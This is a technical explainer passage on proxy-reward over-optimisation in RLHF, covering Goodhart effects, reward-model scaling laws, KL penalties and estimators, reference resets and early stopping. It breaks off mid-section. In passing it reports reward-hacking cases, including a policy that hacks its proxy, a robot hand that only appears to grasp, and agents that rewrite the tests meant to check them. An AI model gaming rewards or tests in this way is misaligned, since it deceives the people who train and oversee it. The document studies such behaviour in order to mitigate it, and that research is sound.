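# Reducing over-optimisation of proxy rewards by changing the policy or the feedback

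## What a proxy reward is and how it is over-optimised

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a program returns a number called the reward, and training makes actions with higher rewards more likely. Designers seldom want something that a program can measure directly. For example, a company training a chat assistant wants correct and useful answers, but during training it can measure only a substitute, such as a score that a second network predicts from past human ratings. This substitute is called the proxy reward, and the goal it approximates is called the true reward. Training against a proxy usually increases the true reward at first. Past some point, the proxy often keeps rising while the true reward falls, and this stage is called over-optimisation. Researchers try to reduce it by limiting how far training can change the system or by changing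 the signal the system learns from.

### The parts of the training loop

A policy is the system being trained, described as a probability distribution over what it might do. A language model asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra" with probability 0.9 and "Sydney" with probability 0.1. Its policy consists of such probabilities for every possible prompt.

Engineers shape the behaviour of most chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a policy that already answers tolerably, sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. They use many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))), where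 r is the score, so only differences in score matter. The reward model then replaces the person and scores new responses in bulk, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards responses that score well. The engineers keep a frozen copy of the starting policy, called the reference policy, as a trusted baseline for measuring how far training has moved the policy.

Best-of-n is a cruder way to use the same reward model. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing any weights. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the score under a gold reward model, a much larger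 model that stands in for the true reward, fell from 0.48 to −0.34. This trend appears only in averages over many prompts. For this riddle, the best of 30,000 responses was a sentence about a pothole with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

To compare such cases one needs a measure of departure from the reference policy, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

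with the average over responses y drawn from the trained policy π. Suppose the reference policy answers a certain question "yes" half the time and the trained policy does so nine times in ten. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the nat being the unit that natural logarithms give.

For best-of-n the divergence has a closed form. Rank the reference policy's responses by proxy score, and let u be a response's rank as a fraction, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Keeping the best of n multiplies the probability of a response at rank u by n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that factor, over the responses that best-of-n keeps, is

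KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

provided that no two responses tie. Four draws therefore cost 0.64 nats, and a thousand cost 5.9.

### Over-optimisation and what resembles it

Researchers use terms in this area loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists over-optimisation, specification gaming and reward tampering as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. Some of these are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies.

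Over-optimisation is a stage of training, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. Reward hacking is a behaviour that scores well on the proxy in a way that fails the true goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A policy may find a hack almost immediately, before the true reward has made any gains it could lose. Another policy may pass the peak of its true reward without using any identifiable trick, as its answers gradually become slightly longer and worse.

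Training instability is a separate problem that does not come from using a proxy. An update that is too large can ruin a policy within a few steps, and the policy then usually loses both proxy reward and true reward. In over-optimisation, proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls.

A merely noisy proxy is the case that people most easily confuse with over-optimisation, and here the mathematics helps. Let the proxy be X + Z, the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both with normal (bell-curve) distributions. Gao and colleagues prove that an option with proxy score x̂ then has an expected true reward of

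E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If signal and noise have equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real, so anyone who takes the proxy at face value will expect too much. But because that fraction is positive, the option with the highest proxy score still has the highest expected true reward. With this kind of noise, selecting harder therefore cannot make expected true reward fall.

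El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on the tails of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, and that the strong law is more likely to apply when extreme errors are not rare enough. A proxy that is accurate on nearly everything may therefore be dangerous to maximise, even though a very noisy one may be safe.

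### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Keith Hoskin recast the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). It now circulates as the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The adage covers several mechanisms, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts into four types.

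Regressional Goodhart is the noisy case just described. Selecting for a high score on a measure means selecting partly for the error in that measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The tallest candidate is probably good but probably not the best. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. The relation may have been only an approximation, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or conditions may have changed, as when the wind exceeds the speed an instrument was designed for and the readings come out too low. In Gao and colleagues' example for language models, longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, so the reward model may score longer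 answers higher even when they are far longer than any in those comparisons.

In causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so intervening on the measure breaks the correlation. For example, a teacher who alters the marks on a report card raises the measure without teaching the students anything. Similarly, answer length predicts quality because informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer makes it longer without adding information.

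Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. The usual example, which may be a legend, is the bounty that British authorities in colonial India offered for dead cobras, which led some people to breed them. The agent may produce any of the other Goodhart effects on purpose, so a measure that is reliable when errors arise by chance can still fail when someone has studied how to exploit it.

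### Why careful design does not yield a safe proxy

One might hope to escape all this with a modest proxy, one that leaves things out but never points the wrong way. Skalse and colleagues examined that hope formally. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ, the discount factor, is at most 1. A policy's value J is its expected return. Two reward functions are hackable if there exist policies π and π′ such that

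J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that a switch from π to π′ is an improvement by one reward function and a loss by the other. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can act at random, this proxy is hackable too. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and 1 for the owner, while one that cleans the attic nine days in ten and the kitchen every day scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 for the owner.

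By the general theorem, two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all randomised policies only if one of them is constant, so that every policy has the same value under it, or the two rank all policies identically. A policy's value is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards, so each reward function defines a single direction of improvement in the space of visit counts. Unless the two directions coincide, some change in the visit counts raises the value under one reward function and lowers it under the other. Any set of policies with volume in this space has room for such a change. The set of nearly optimal policies also has volume, so restricting attention to it does not rule out hacking.

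Finite sets of policies are an exception. For these, there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, as long as the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this small condition to the original theorem. The exception is of little help in practice, because the probabilities in a neural network's policy vary continuously.

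The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a pair of policies as evidence of hackability even if training would never reach them. It also treats a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward as seriously as the reverse, although optimising the proxy is unlikely to produce the former. A hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking, either. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee from the proxy alone, but measurement is needed to find out how much goes wrong, how soon, and under how much optimisation.

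### The founding measurement

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every point of a training curve, so Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They scaled the gold scores to unit variance and set the reference policy's average to zero. The runs had no KL penalty, except in one test, where the penalty only acted like earlier stopping.

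With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gold reward, the results fitted two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α determines the early gain and β the later loss. The researchers chose the formulas by trying various forms, not by deriving them from theory, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. There is stronger evidence for the best-of-n formula, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and its predictions held when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

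Aouad and colleagues help explain why the square root appears. They treat responses as having normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and bound the gain of any policy that diverges by at most K nats from a reference policy that ignores rewards. For every positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, and choosing t to minimise this bound gives σ√(2K). The limit applies even to a perfect optimiser with perfect information, so each further unit of reward requires more divergence than the last.

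If α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the best-of-n formula, values chosen for illustration, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where it equals α²/(4β) = 1.25. It falls back to zero at d = α/β = 5.

| Responses drawn (n) | KL in nats | d | True reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
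| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

Four draws bring more than half of the attainable gain. The curve is so flat near its peak that 100 draws and 60,000 draws give nearly the same true reward, and wiping out the gain would take 200 billion draws, which nobody will ever make. Under these values, over-optimisation by best-of-n mostly wastes computation. Over-optimisation by reinforcement learning can do more harm, because it can move a policy much further from the reference without drawing billions of responses per prompt.

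### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did predictably better. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters in the proxy. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted all sizes, and only β fell as the proxy grew. In the worked case, halving β to 0.1 would double the height of the peak and move it from 6.25 to 25 nats.

Gao and colleagues interpreted the coefficients using the four Goodhart effects. Proxy scores grow roughly in proportion to d, so the gap between their slope and α measures the regressional loss. β mostly reflects the extremal loss, which they considered the main cause of the downturn. On this interpretation, larger reward models stay more accurate on unfamiliar responses. They did not expect adversarial effects from models as weak as theirs, and warned that the laws might stop holding once such effects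 appeared. That warning is more relevant now that Wang and colleagues can list agents that rewrite the tests meant to check them.

More comparisons helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models hardly beat chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons made a substantial difference, which four passes over the same 2,000 did not. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their law, the attainable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed. Leaving constants aside, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the maximum gain by only about a quarter.

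Policy size seemed to have little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covered only two sizes.

A good score on a fixed test does not guarantee a good training signal either. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge which of two stories is better and used their verdicts to train other models to write, with a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but judges that gave only a verdict produced the writer with the higher peak gold rating in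 seven of eight matched settings. With one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating rose to 803 on the Elo scale, which is computed from pairwise wins, then fell to 501 by step 460. By then, the writer trained with an off-the-shelf judge of the same size and type was at 542. The two groups of judges also differed in training method, so reasoning itself may not explain the worse results. Larger verdict-only judges did help, even when they were larger than the writer.

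A high proxy score is an unreliable sign of quality. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models using best-of-n sampling with n up to 405, a KL divergence of about 5 nats. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave the highest proxy scores and the lowest gold scores.

A weakness of all these experiments is that the gold standard is itself a network. Gao and colleagues point out that its errors may correlate with those of the proxies, and that a gold model cannot measure the gap between what raters choose and what they really want. They mention an experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge was trained on Reddit votes and agrees with 79% of them on held-out pairs of human-written stories, but nobody has established how well it judges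 the output of a heavily optimised policy. The existence of a peak is well supported, but its position in a deployed system cannot be read off these curves.

### Why KL divergence cannot compare optimisers

The same number of nats can represent different amounts of optimisation, because KL divergence counts every change in the policy, including changes that don't affect the reward. Suppose the reference policy writes "do not" and "don't" equally often, and training happens to settle on "don't". Each occurrence adds log 2, or 0.69 nats. Ten of them in a response add 6.9 nats, which is further than the peak of the worked case, without changing either the proxy or the true reward. A tiny change in the right place can also alter behaviour a good deal while adding almost no nats.

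Divergence from the reference policy grows very differently under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n stays near the reference policy, and its divergence grows only with log n. In reinforcement learning each update builds on the one before, and Gao and colleagues found that divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The gold score therefore rose and later fell at much larger divergences than under best-of-n. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked far more alike, though reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold score. Divergence thus works well enough as a measure within a single method, but a limit of 6 nats that suits one optimiser may be far too tight for another.

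### Short-term proxies

Some proxies go wrong because they are short-term, meaning they are measured before the consequences that people care about. A recommender system registers a click within seconds, but its data does not show whether the reader is glad of the article a month later. A rater who compares two pieces of advice cannot see how either would turn out. Training can also make a reward short-term through the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps ahead counts for about half a percent of its full value, even if it is measured accurately.

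More data does not fix this, because averaging over millions of clicks removes random noise but still does not measure readers' satisfaction a month later. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, much of the danger is causal. An interesting article causes both the click and the later satisfaction, so the two are correlated in the records. The optimiser then finds headlines that produce clicks without the satisfaction.

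### Two places to intervene

In the best-of-n formula, R = d(α − βd), engineers can change d, the policy's distance from the reference policy, or α and β, which depend on the feedback. To limit the policy, they can penalise this distance, stop training when it reaches a chosen value, or replace KL divergence with a measure that leaves fewer loopholes. To change the feedback, they can trust the reward model less where it is uncertain, bound or filter its scores, collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes, judge later outcomes, or repair the tests that compute the reward. Limits on the policy are the natural starting point because they require no new comparisons.

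## The KL penalty: treating the reference policy as a prior

The most common limit on the policy is a penalty on its KL divergence from the reference policy. With π₀ for the reference policy, π for the trained one and r for the proxy reward, training maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average is over responses y drawn from π. The coefficient β is a price: each nat of divergence costs β units of reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a statistical reason for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the region where the reward model learned.

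### The policy that maximises the objective

The objective has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over responses from π, so they combine into one:

J(π) = E[r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y))] = −β·E[log(π(y) / (π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)))].

The quantity π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

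Substituting this gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*. Lambert derives this in much the same way in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models. The result predates its use in language models, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) traces it to 2010 work by Peters and colleagues.

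Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β that suits one reward model may therefore be far too small for another whose scores vary more widely. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the policy, because Z cancels it. If two responses have equal rewards, their relative probabilities stay the same as in π₀.

### Bayesian inference with the reward as evidence

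*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that π* has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood of the evidence, and π* is the posterior. This reading is literal, for example, when β = 1 and r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then π* is the distribution of the reference policy's texts, given that they are inoffensive.

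Suppose π₀ gives a polite reply with probability 0.6 and a curt one with probability 0.4, and a classifier puts their chances of being inoffensive at 0.9 and 0.3. The curt reply's probability falls to 0.12/(0.54 + 0.12), or 0.18. Halving β squares the likelihood, as if a second, independent classifier had given the same probabilities, and the curt reply's probability falls to 0.07. On this reading, β determines how much evidence a given score provides.

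This explains why the penalty prevents a policy from collapsing to a single response. Every response that π₀ can produce keeps some probability, whereas without the penalty the best policy puts all its probability on whichever response scores highest. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would happen even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward, and they cite losses of fluency or diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

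That guarantee applies to π*, which a trained network only approximates. If π* divides its probability equally between two styles of solution, a policy that uses just one of them diverges from π* by log 2, so its objective is only 0.69β lower. Training can easily settle on such a policy. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that runs with this penalty produced a single style of solution, whereas runs with a penalty on the reverse direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π), produced several.

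Even where the penalty preserves variety, its effect on the share of problems solved differs greatly between tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model with β up to 0.3 and compared it with replay, a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. On the PantryPlan task, where the initial policy was already varied, the strongest penalty gave a diversity score of 0.931, against 0.557 for replay, and the model solved slightly more problems within eight attempts (0.825 against 0.797). On the MathIR task, the same β also gave more diversity, but the share of problems solved fell to 0.207, against 0.816 for replay. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory, that the penalty helps when the base model is already capable and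 may hinder learning when it is weak.

The Bayesian reading doesn't address whether the reward is right. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given, and Bayes' rule gives a posterior whether the evidence is true or false. Their account does separate two failures, choosing the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly. Over-optimisation is mainly the first kind, so a better optimiser won't fix it and may make it worse. They concede that their account gives little help in choosing settings such as β.

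### Which hacks a prior blocks

A small example shows how much π* depends on β. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The first is dull and harmless, with prior probability 0.70 and proxy and true rewards of 0. The second is better, with prior probability 0.299 and proxy and true rewards of 1. The third is a hack, with prior probability 0.001, a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of −2. The formula for π* gives the following.

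| β | First response | Second response | Hack | Proxy reward | True reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.304 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.581 | 0.409 | 0.010 | 0.460 | 0.389 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 0.534 | 0.444 | 0.021 | 0.551 | 0.402 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.489 | 0.089 | 0.936 | 0.311 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.089 | 0.883 | 4.505 | −1.678 | 5.79 |

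At β = 2 the hack is ten times as likely as before, but the prior gave it such a low probability that the shift towards the second response still raises true reward overall. True reward peaks near β = 1.5, where the hack still makes up only about 2% of responses. By β = 1 most of the gain in true reward is gone, and at β = 0.5 the policy produces the hack nearly nine times in ten. Proxy reward rises with each decrease in β in the table.

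The ratio of two responses' probabilities under π* determines when the prior stops blocking a hack. One response becomes more probable than another when its advantage in proxy reward exceeds β times the logarithm of the prior odds against it. Here the hack's proxy reward is 4 units higher than the second response's, and the prior odds against it are 299 to 1, whose logarithm is 5.70. The hack therefore becomes the more probable of the two when β falls below 4/5.70, or 0.70. Expected true reward turns negative at a higher β, about 0.80, because each hack does twice as much harm as a good response does good.

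The threshold depends directly on the hack's reward but only on the logarithm of its prior probability. If that prior were one in a million, the threshold would fall from 0.70 to 0.32, so making the hack a thousand times rarer roughly halves the smallest β that engineers can safely use. Raising the hack's proxy reward from 5 to 10 would then push the threshold back up to 0.71. A language model rarely gives any response a probability of exactly zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, so the prior rules out few hacks entirely.

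The penalty does much less to suppress faults that are common under the reference policy. If the reference policy produced the third response one time in ten, β would have to stay above 3.65 just to keep it rarer than the second response. A prior therefore protects reasonably well against bizarre outputs with moderately inflated scores, but poorly against flattery or padding that the reference policy already produces. It also can't distinguish a rare hack from a rare good answer, so the penalty would have held the third response back just as strongly if it had truly been worth 5.

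In this example, there is always a value of β that improves on the reference policy. This is not true of every proxy, and with some kinds of error the penalty provably gives no protection.

### In the reward or in the loss

Nobody can sum over every possible response to compute the KL divergence of a language model, so engineers estimate it from the responses that the policy samples. For a sampled response, let δ = log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Three estimates are in common use:

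k1 = δ,  k2 = δ²/2,  k3 = exp(−δ) − 1 + δ.

One option is to subtract the penalty, βδ, from the score and train on the result like any other reward. In practice, training applies a share of the penalty at each token, roughly a word or part of a word, and adds the reward model's score at the end of the response, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that using k1 this way gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, the direction in which training should change the policy.

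The other option is to put the penalty in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and differentiate the estimate directly. This is riskier because it ignores how changing the policy also changes which responses it samples. With k1, the average gradient is zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. The average is the sum of π(y)·∇log π(y) over all responses, which equals the gradient of their total probability, and that total is always 1. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) states that k2 gives the correct gradient as long as the responses come from the current policy.

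Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt, puts k3 in the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* finds that k3, used this way, estimates the divergence correctly but gives a biased gradient. The bias matters most for hacks. The correct gradient pushes against a response in proportion to δ, whereas k3 pushes in proportion to 1 − exp(−δ), which never exceeds 1. For the hack in the last row of the table, which has become 883 times as likely as it was in π₀, the correct push is 6.8 and k3's is just under 1.

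If each response is a single choice, the average gradient of k3 is that of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. This penalises the policy for dropping responses that π₀ used to give, but hardly penalises it for adopting responses that π₀ almost never gave. In the three-response example at β = 1, the optimum under this penalty produces the hack with probability 0.79 instead of 0.09, and true reward falls to −1.50. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves more generally that, under this penalty, the total probability of all strategies except the highest-scoring one is at most β divided by that strategy's lead in reward. The bound holds however rare the highest-scoring strategy was in π₀, as long as its probability was above zero. For long responses, k3 matches this divergence only token by token, and a policy that never samples a hack cannot learn it. Even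 so, two training runs with the same β may have very different protection against hacking.

### Letting β chase a target

Because β has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards, an engineer may find it easier to choose a divergence and let β adjust. The first work to apply RLHF to language models, by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, did this with a feedback controller that Lambert reproduces. After each batch it computes the relative error

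e = (KL − KL_target)/KL_target,

clips it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1·e. If the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 6.6, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 9 nats the error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. That is the largest step the controller allows, and doubling β takes about 35 updates. An earlier variant of PPO was much blunter and doubled or halved β around its target.

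The controller makes experiments comparable, since runs with different random seeds end at about the same divergence. But it regulates only the size of the divergence, regardless of whether it comes from better responses or from hacking. In the three-response example, a target of 5.79 nats would lead it to β = 0.5 and a policy that mostly hacks. It may also respond too slowly to a policy that finds a hack within a few updates.

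According to Lambert, current practice has returned to a small fixed β, and many recipes that train on automatic checks drop the penalty. A separate question is whether a penalty achieves anything that stopping training earlier would not.

### Resetting the reference policy

A fixed reference policy hinders learning more as training goes on. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, code and puzzles, found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates, even with β at only 0.0001. Whenever validation scores fell or levelled off, the engineers replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained policy and reset the optimiser's state. One reset restored coding performance after a sharp decline. Resets did not solve every problem, and in the third of eight successive runs the engineers changed the reward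 to penalise responses that failed to end properly, because the model had begun to repeat its answers without stopping.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason why a fixed reference can stall training. They measure how many samples a policy needs, on average, to produce one optimal response. They construct a problem in which the starting policy needs at most 6, but basic policy-gradient training increases that number exponentially even as expected reward improves. Progress then almost stops, because the policy hardly ever samples the response it should learn. A KL penalty towards the starting policy doesn't prevent this, because it must be weak to permit a nearly optimal final policy, and a weak penalty counteracts the change only after optimal responses have become rare. Repeatedly resetting the reference allows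 a strong penalty within each round while still letting the policy move far over many rounds. The analysis assumes that the reward is correct, so it supports resets as a way to learn faster but is not evidence that they prevent reward hacking.

Resetting the reference policy is risky when the reward is wrong, because each reset multiplies the previous optimum by exp(r/β) again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that k rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/k. In Bayesian terms, the posterior becomes the new prior and the same evidence is counted again. In the three-response example, starting from β = 2, the true reward after successive rounds is 0.389, 0.311, −0.59 and −1.68. No round moves the policy more than 0.51 nats from its own reference, but after four rounds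 it is 5.79 nats from the original, so an engineer who monitored only the divergence from the latest reference would miss the problem.

Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless got better results with resets. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and compared two versions of GRPO, one with a tuned fixed penalty and one with a reset every 200 steps. The figures are win rates against reference summaries, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model.

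| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In one comparison, a run with resets at β = 0.3 and a run with a fixed reference at β = 0.06 reached about the same proxy reward, as the equivalence predicts, but the run with resets reached a significantly higher gold reward. Lowering β in steps, so that each stage had the same theoretical optimum as the corresponding round of resets, gave only part of this improvement.

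Ackermann and colleagues attribute the rest to the path training takes. Late in each round, after the proxy reward has levelled off, the policy drifts towards flat regions, where small changes to its weights barely alter the reward. They found that the reward model was also more accurate there. Their proof of a link between flatness and accuracy assumes continuous actions, which text does not have, and they admit that a proxy could be both flat and wrong. The placement of the penalty may also matter, because they put it in the loss. If their software used k3 there, as GRPO normally does, resets are only loosely equivalent to a smaller β in their runs.

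Resets did less well in their tests on general instructions. With a language model as the judge, resets scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% for three model sizes, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for a fixed penalty. When they repeated the whole process three times for the middle size, resets won only in the repetition with the most accurate reward model. Penalising the size of the gradient directly, with no KL penalty, beat both methods at all three sizes. Resets seem to help when the reward model is accurate, which is when over-optimisation is least of a problem.

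### Limiting each update

PPO and GRPO also use clipping, which is easy to mistake for the KL penalty. After sampling a batch of responses from the current policy π_t, they compute the ratio π(y)/π_t(y) for each token and remove any incentive to push it outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. This keeps one batch from changing the policy too much, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can move over many updates. A response whose probability rises by 20% at every update goes from 0.001 to 0.85 in 37 updates. In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, clipping mainly limits the sampling error that large ratios cause, while the penalty towards a reference makes each stage of learning tractable.

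He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two restraints come into conflict. The policy must stay near both π₀ and π_t, and as π_t moves away from π₀ the region that satisfies both shrinks. Their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, replaces the pair with one weighted penalty,

β·(α·KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α)·KL(π ‖ π_t)),

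where α lies between 0 and 1. They prove that this equals a single KL penalty towards a blend of the two policies, proportional to π₀^α·π_t^(1−α). The optimum for each step is that blend multiplied by exp(A/β) and normalised, where A, the advantage, is a response's reward minus the average for its prompt.

If training solves each step exactly and does not rescale the rewards, the policy always has the form π₀·exp(s·r)/Z, and each step changes s to (1 − α)s + 1/β. Over many steps, s settles at 1/(αβ), so the policy ends where an ordinary penalty with coefficient αβ would have put it. In the three-response example, β = 2 and α = 0.5 lead gradually to the policy for β = 1, with a true reward of 0.311. With α = 0, s grows without limit, and the method resets the reference policy at every step. The experiments by He and colleagues are consistent with this. As they reduced α, scores and response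 length both rose, and at α = 0 the model wrote needlessly long responses and failed to end 8% of them.

Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR) applies this idea by sampling responses from π_t and training the policy to imitate them. Each response's weight increases with its advantage and decreases if π_t already produces it more often than π₀ did. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, DAR's responses beat the starting model's in 92.4% of comparisons on average across summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, against 85.2% for GRPO. Nearly all of the gain over GRPO came from summarisation and helpfulness, and the difference on harmlessness was within the error (85.8% against 85.5%). With a newer base model and GPT-5.1 as the judge, DAR averaged 82.6% and the best alternative averaged 76.7%.

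These results are better evidence that DAR trains efficiently than that it protects against reward hacking. Language models both provided the training signal and judged the results, and He and colleagues did not track a gold reward through training to see whether it peaked and fell. Their plots of reward against divergence also measure DAR's distance from the blend of π₀ and π_t, which is more lenient than measuring distance from π₀ alone. The unified penalty makes the trade-off between the two restraints explicit, but the choice of αβ still determines how strongly the proxy reward influences the policy.

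## How far to optimise: early stopping and divergence budgets

An engineer can also limit optimisation without a penalty, by stopping training once the policy reaches a chosen KL divergence from the reference policy. This limit is a divergence budget, and the 2025 book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes much RLHF research as the study of how to spend it. If a penalty only holds the policy at a point that training would have passed through anyway, the engineer can penalise or stop early, whichever is more convenient. Both methods require someone to choose the size of the budget.

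### Does a penalty do more than stop training sooner?

Gao and colleagues tested this with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. They trained the policy with several KL penalty strengths, and all the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against divergence. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off at a smaller divergence, and stopping the unpenalised run at that divergence would have given the same gold reward.

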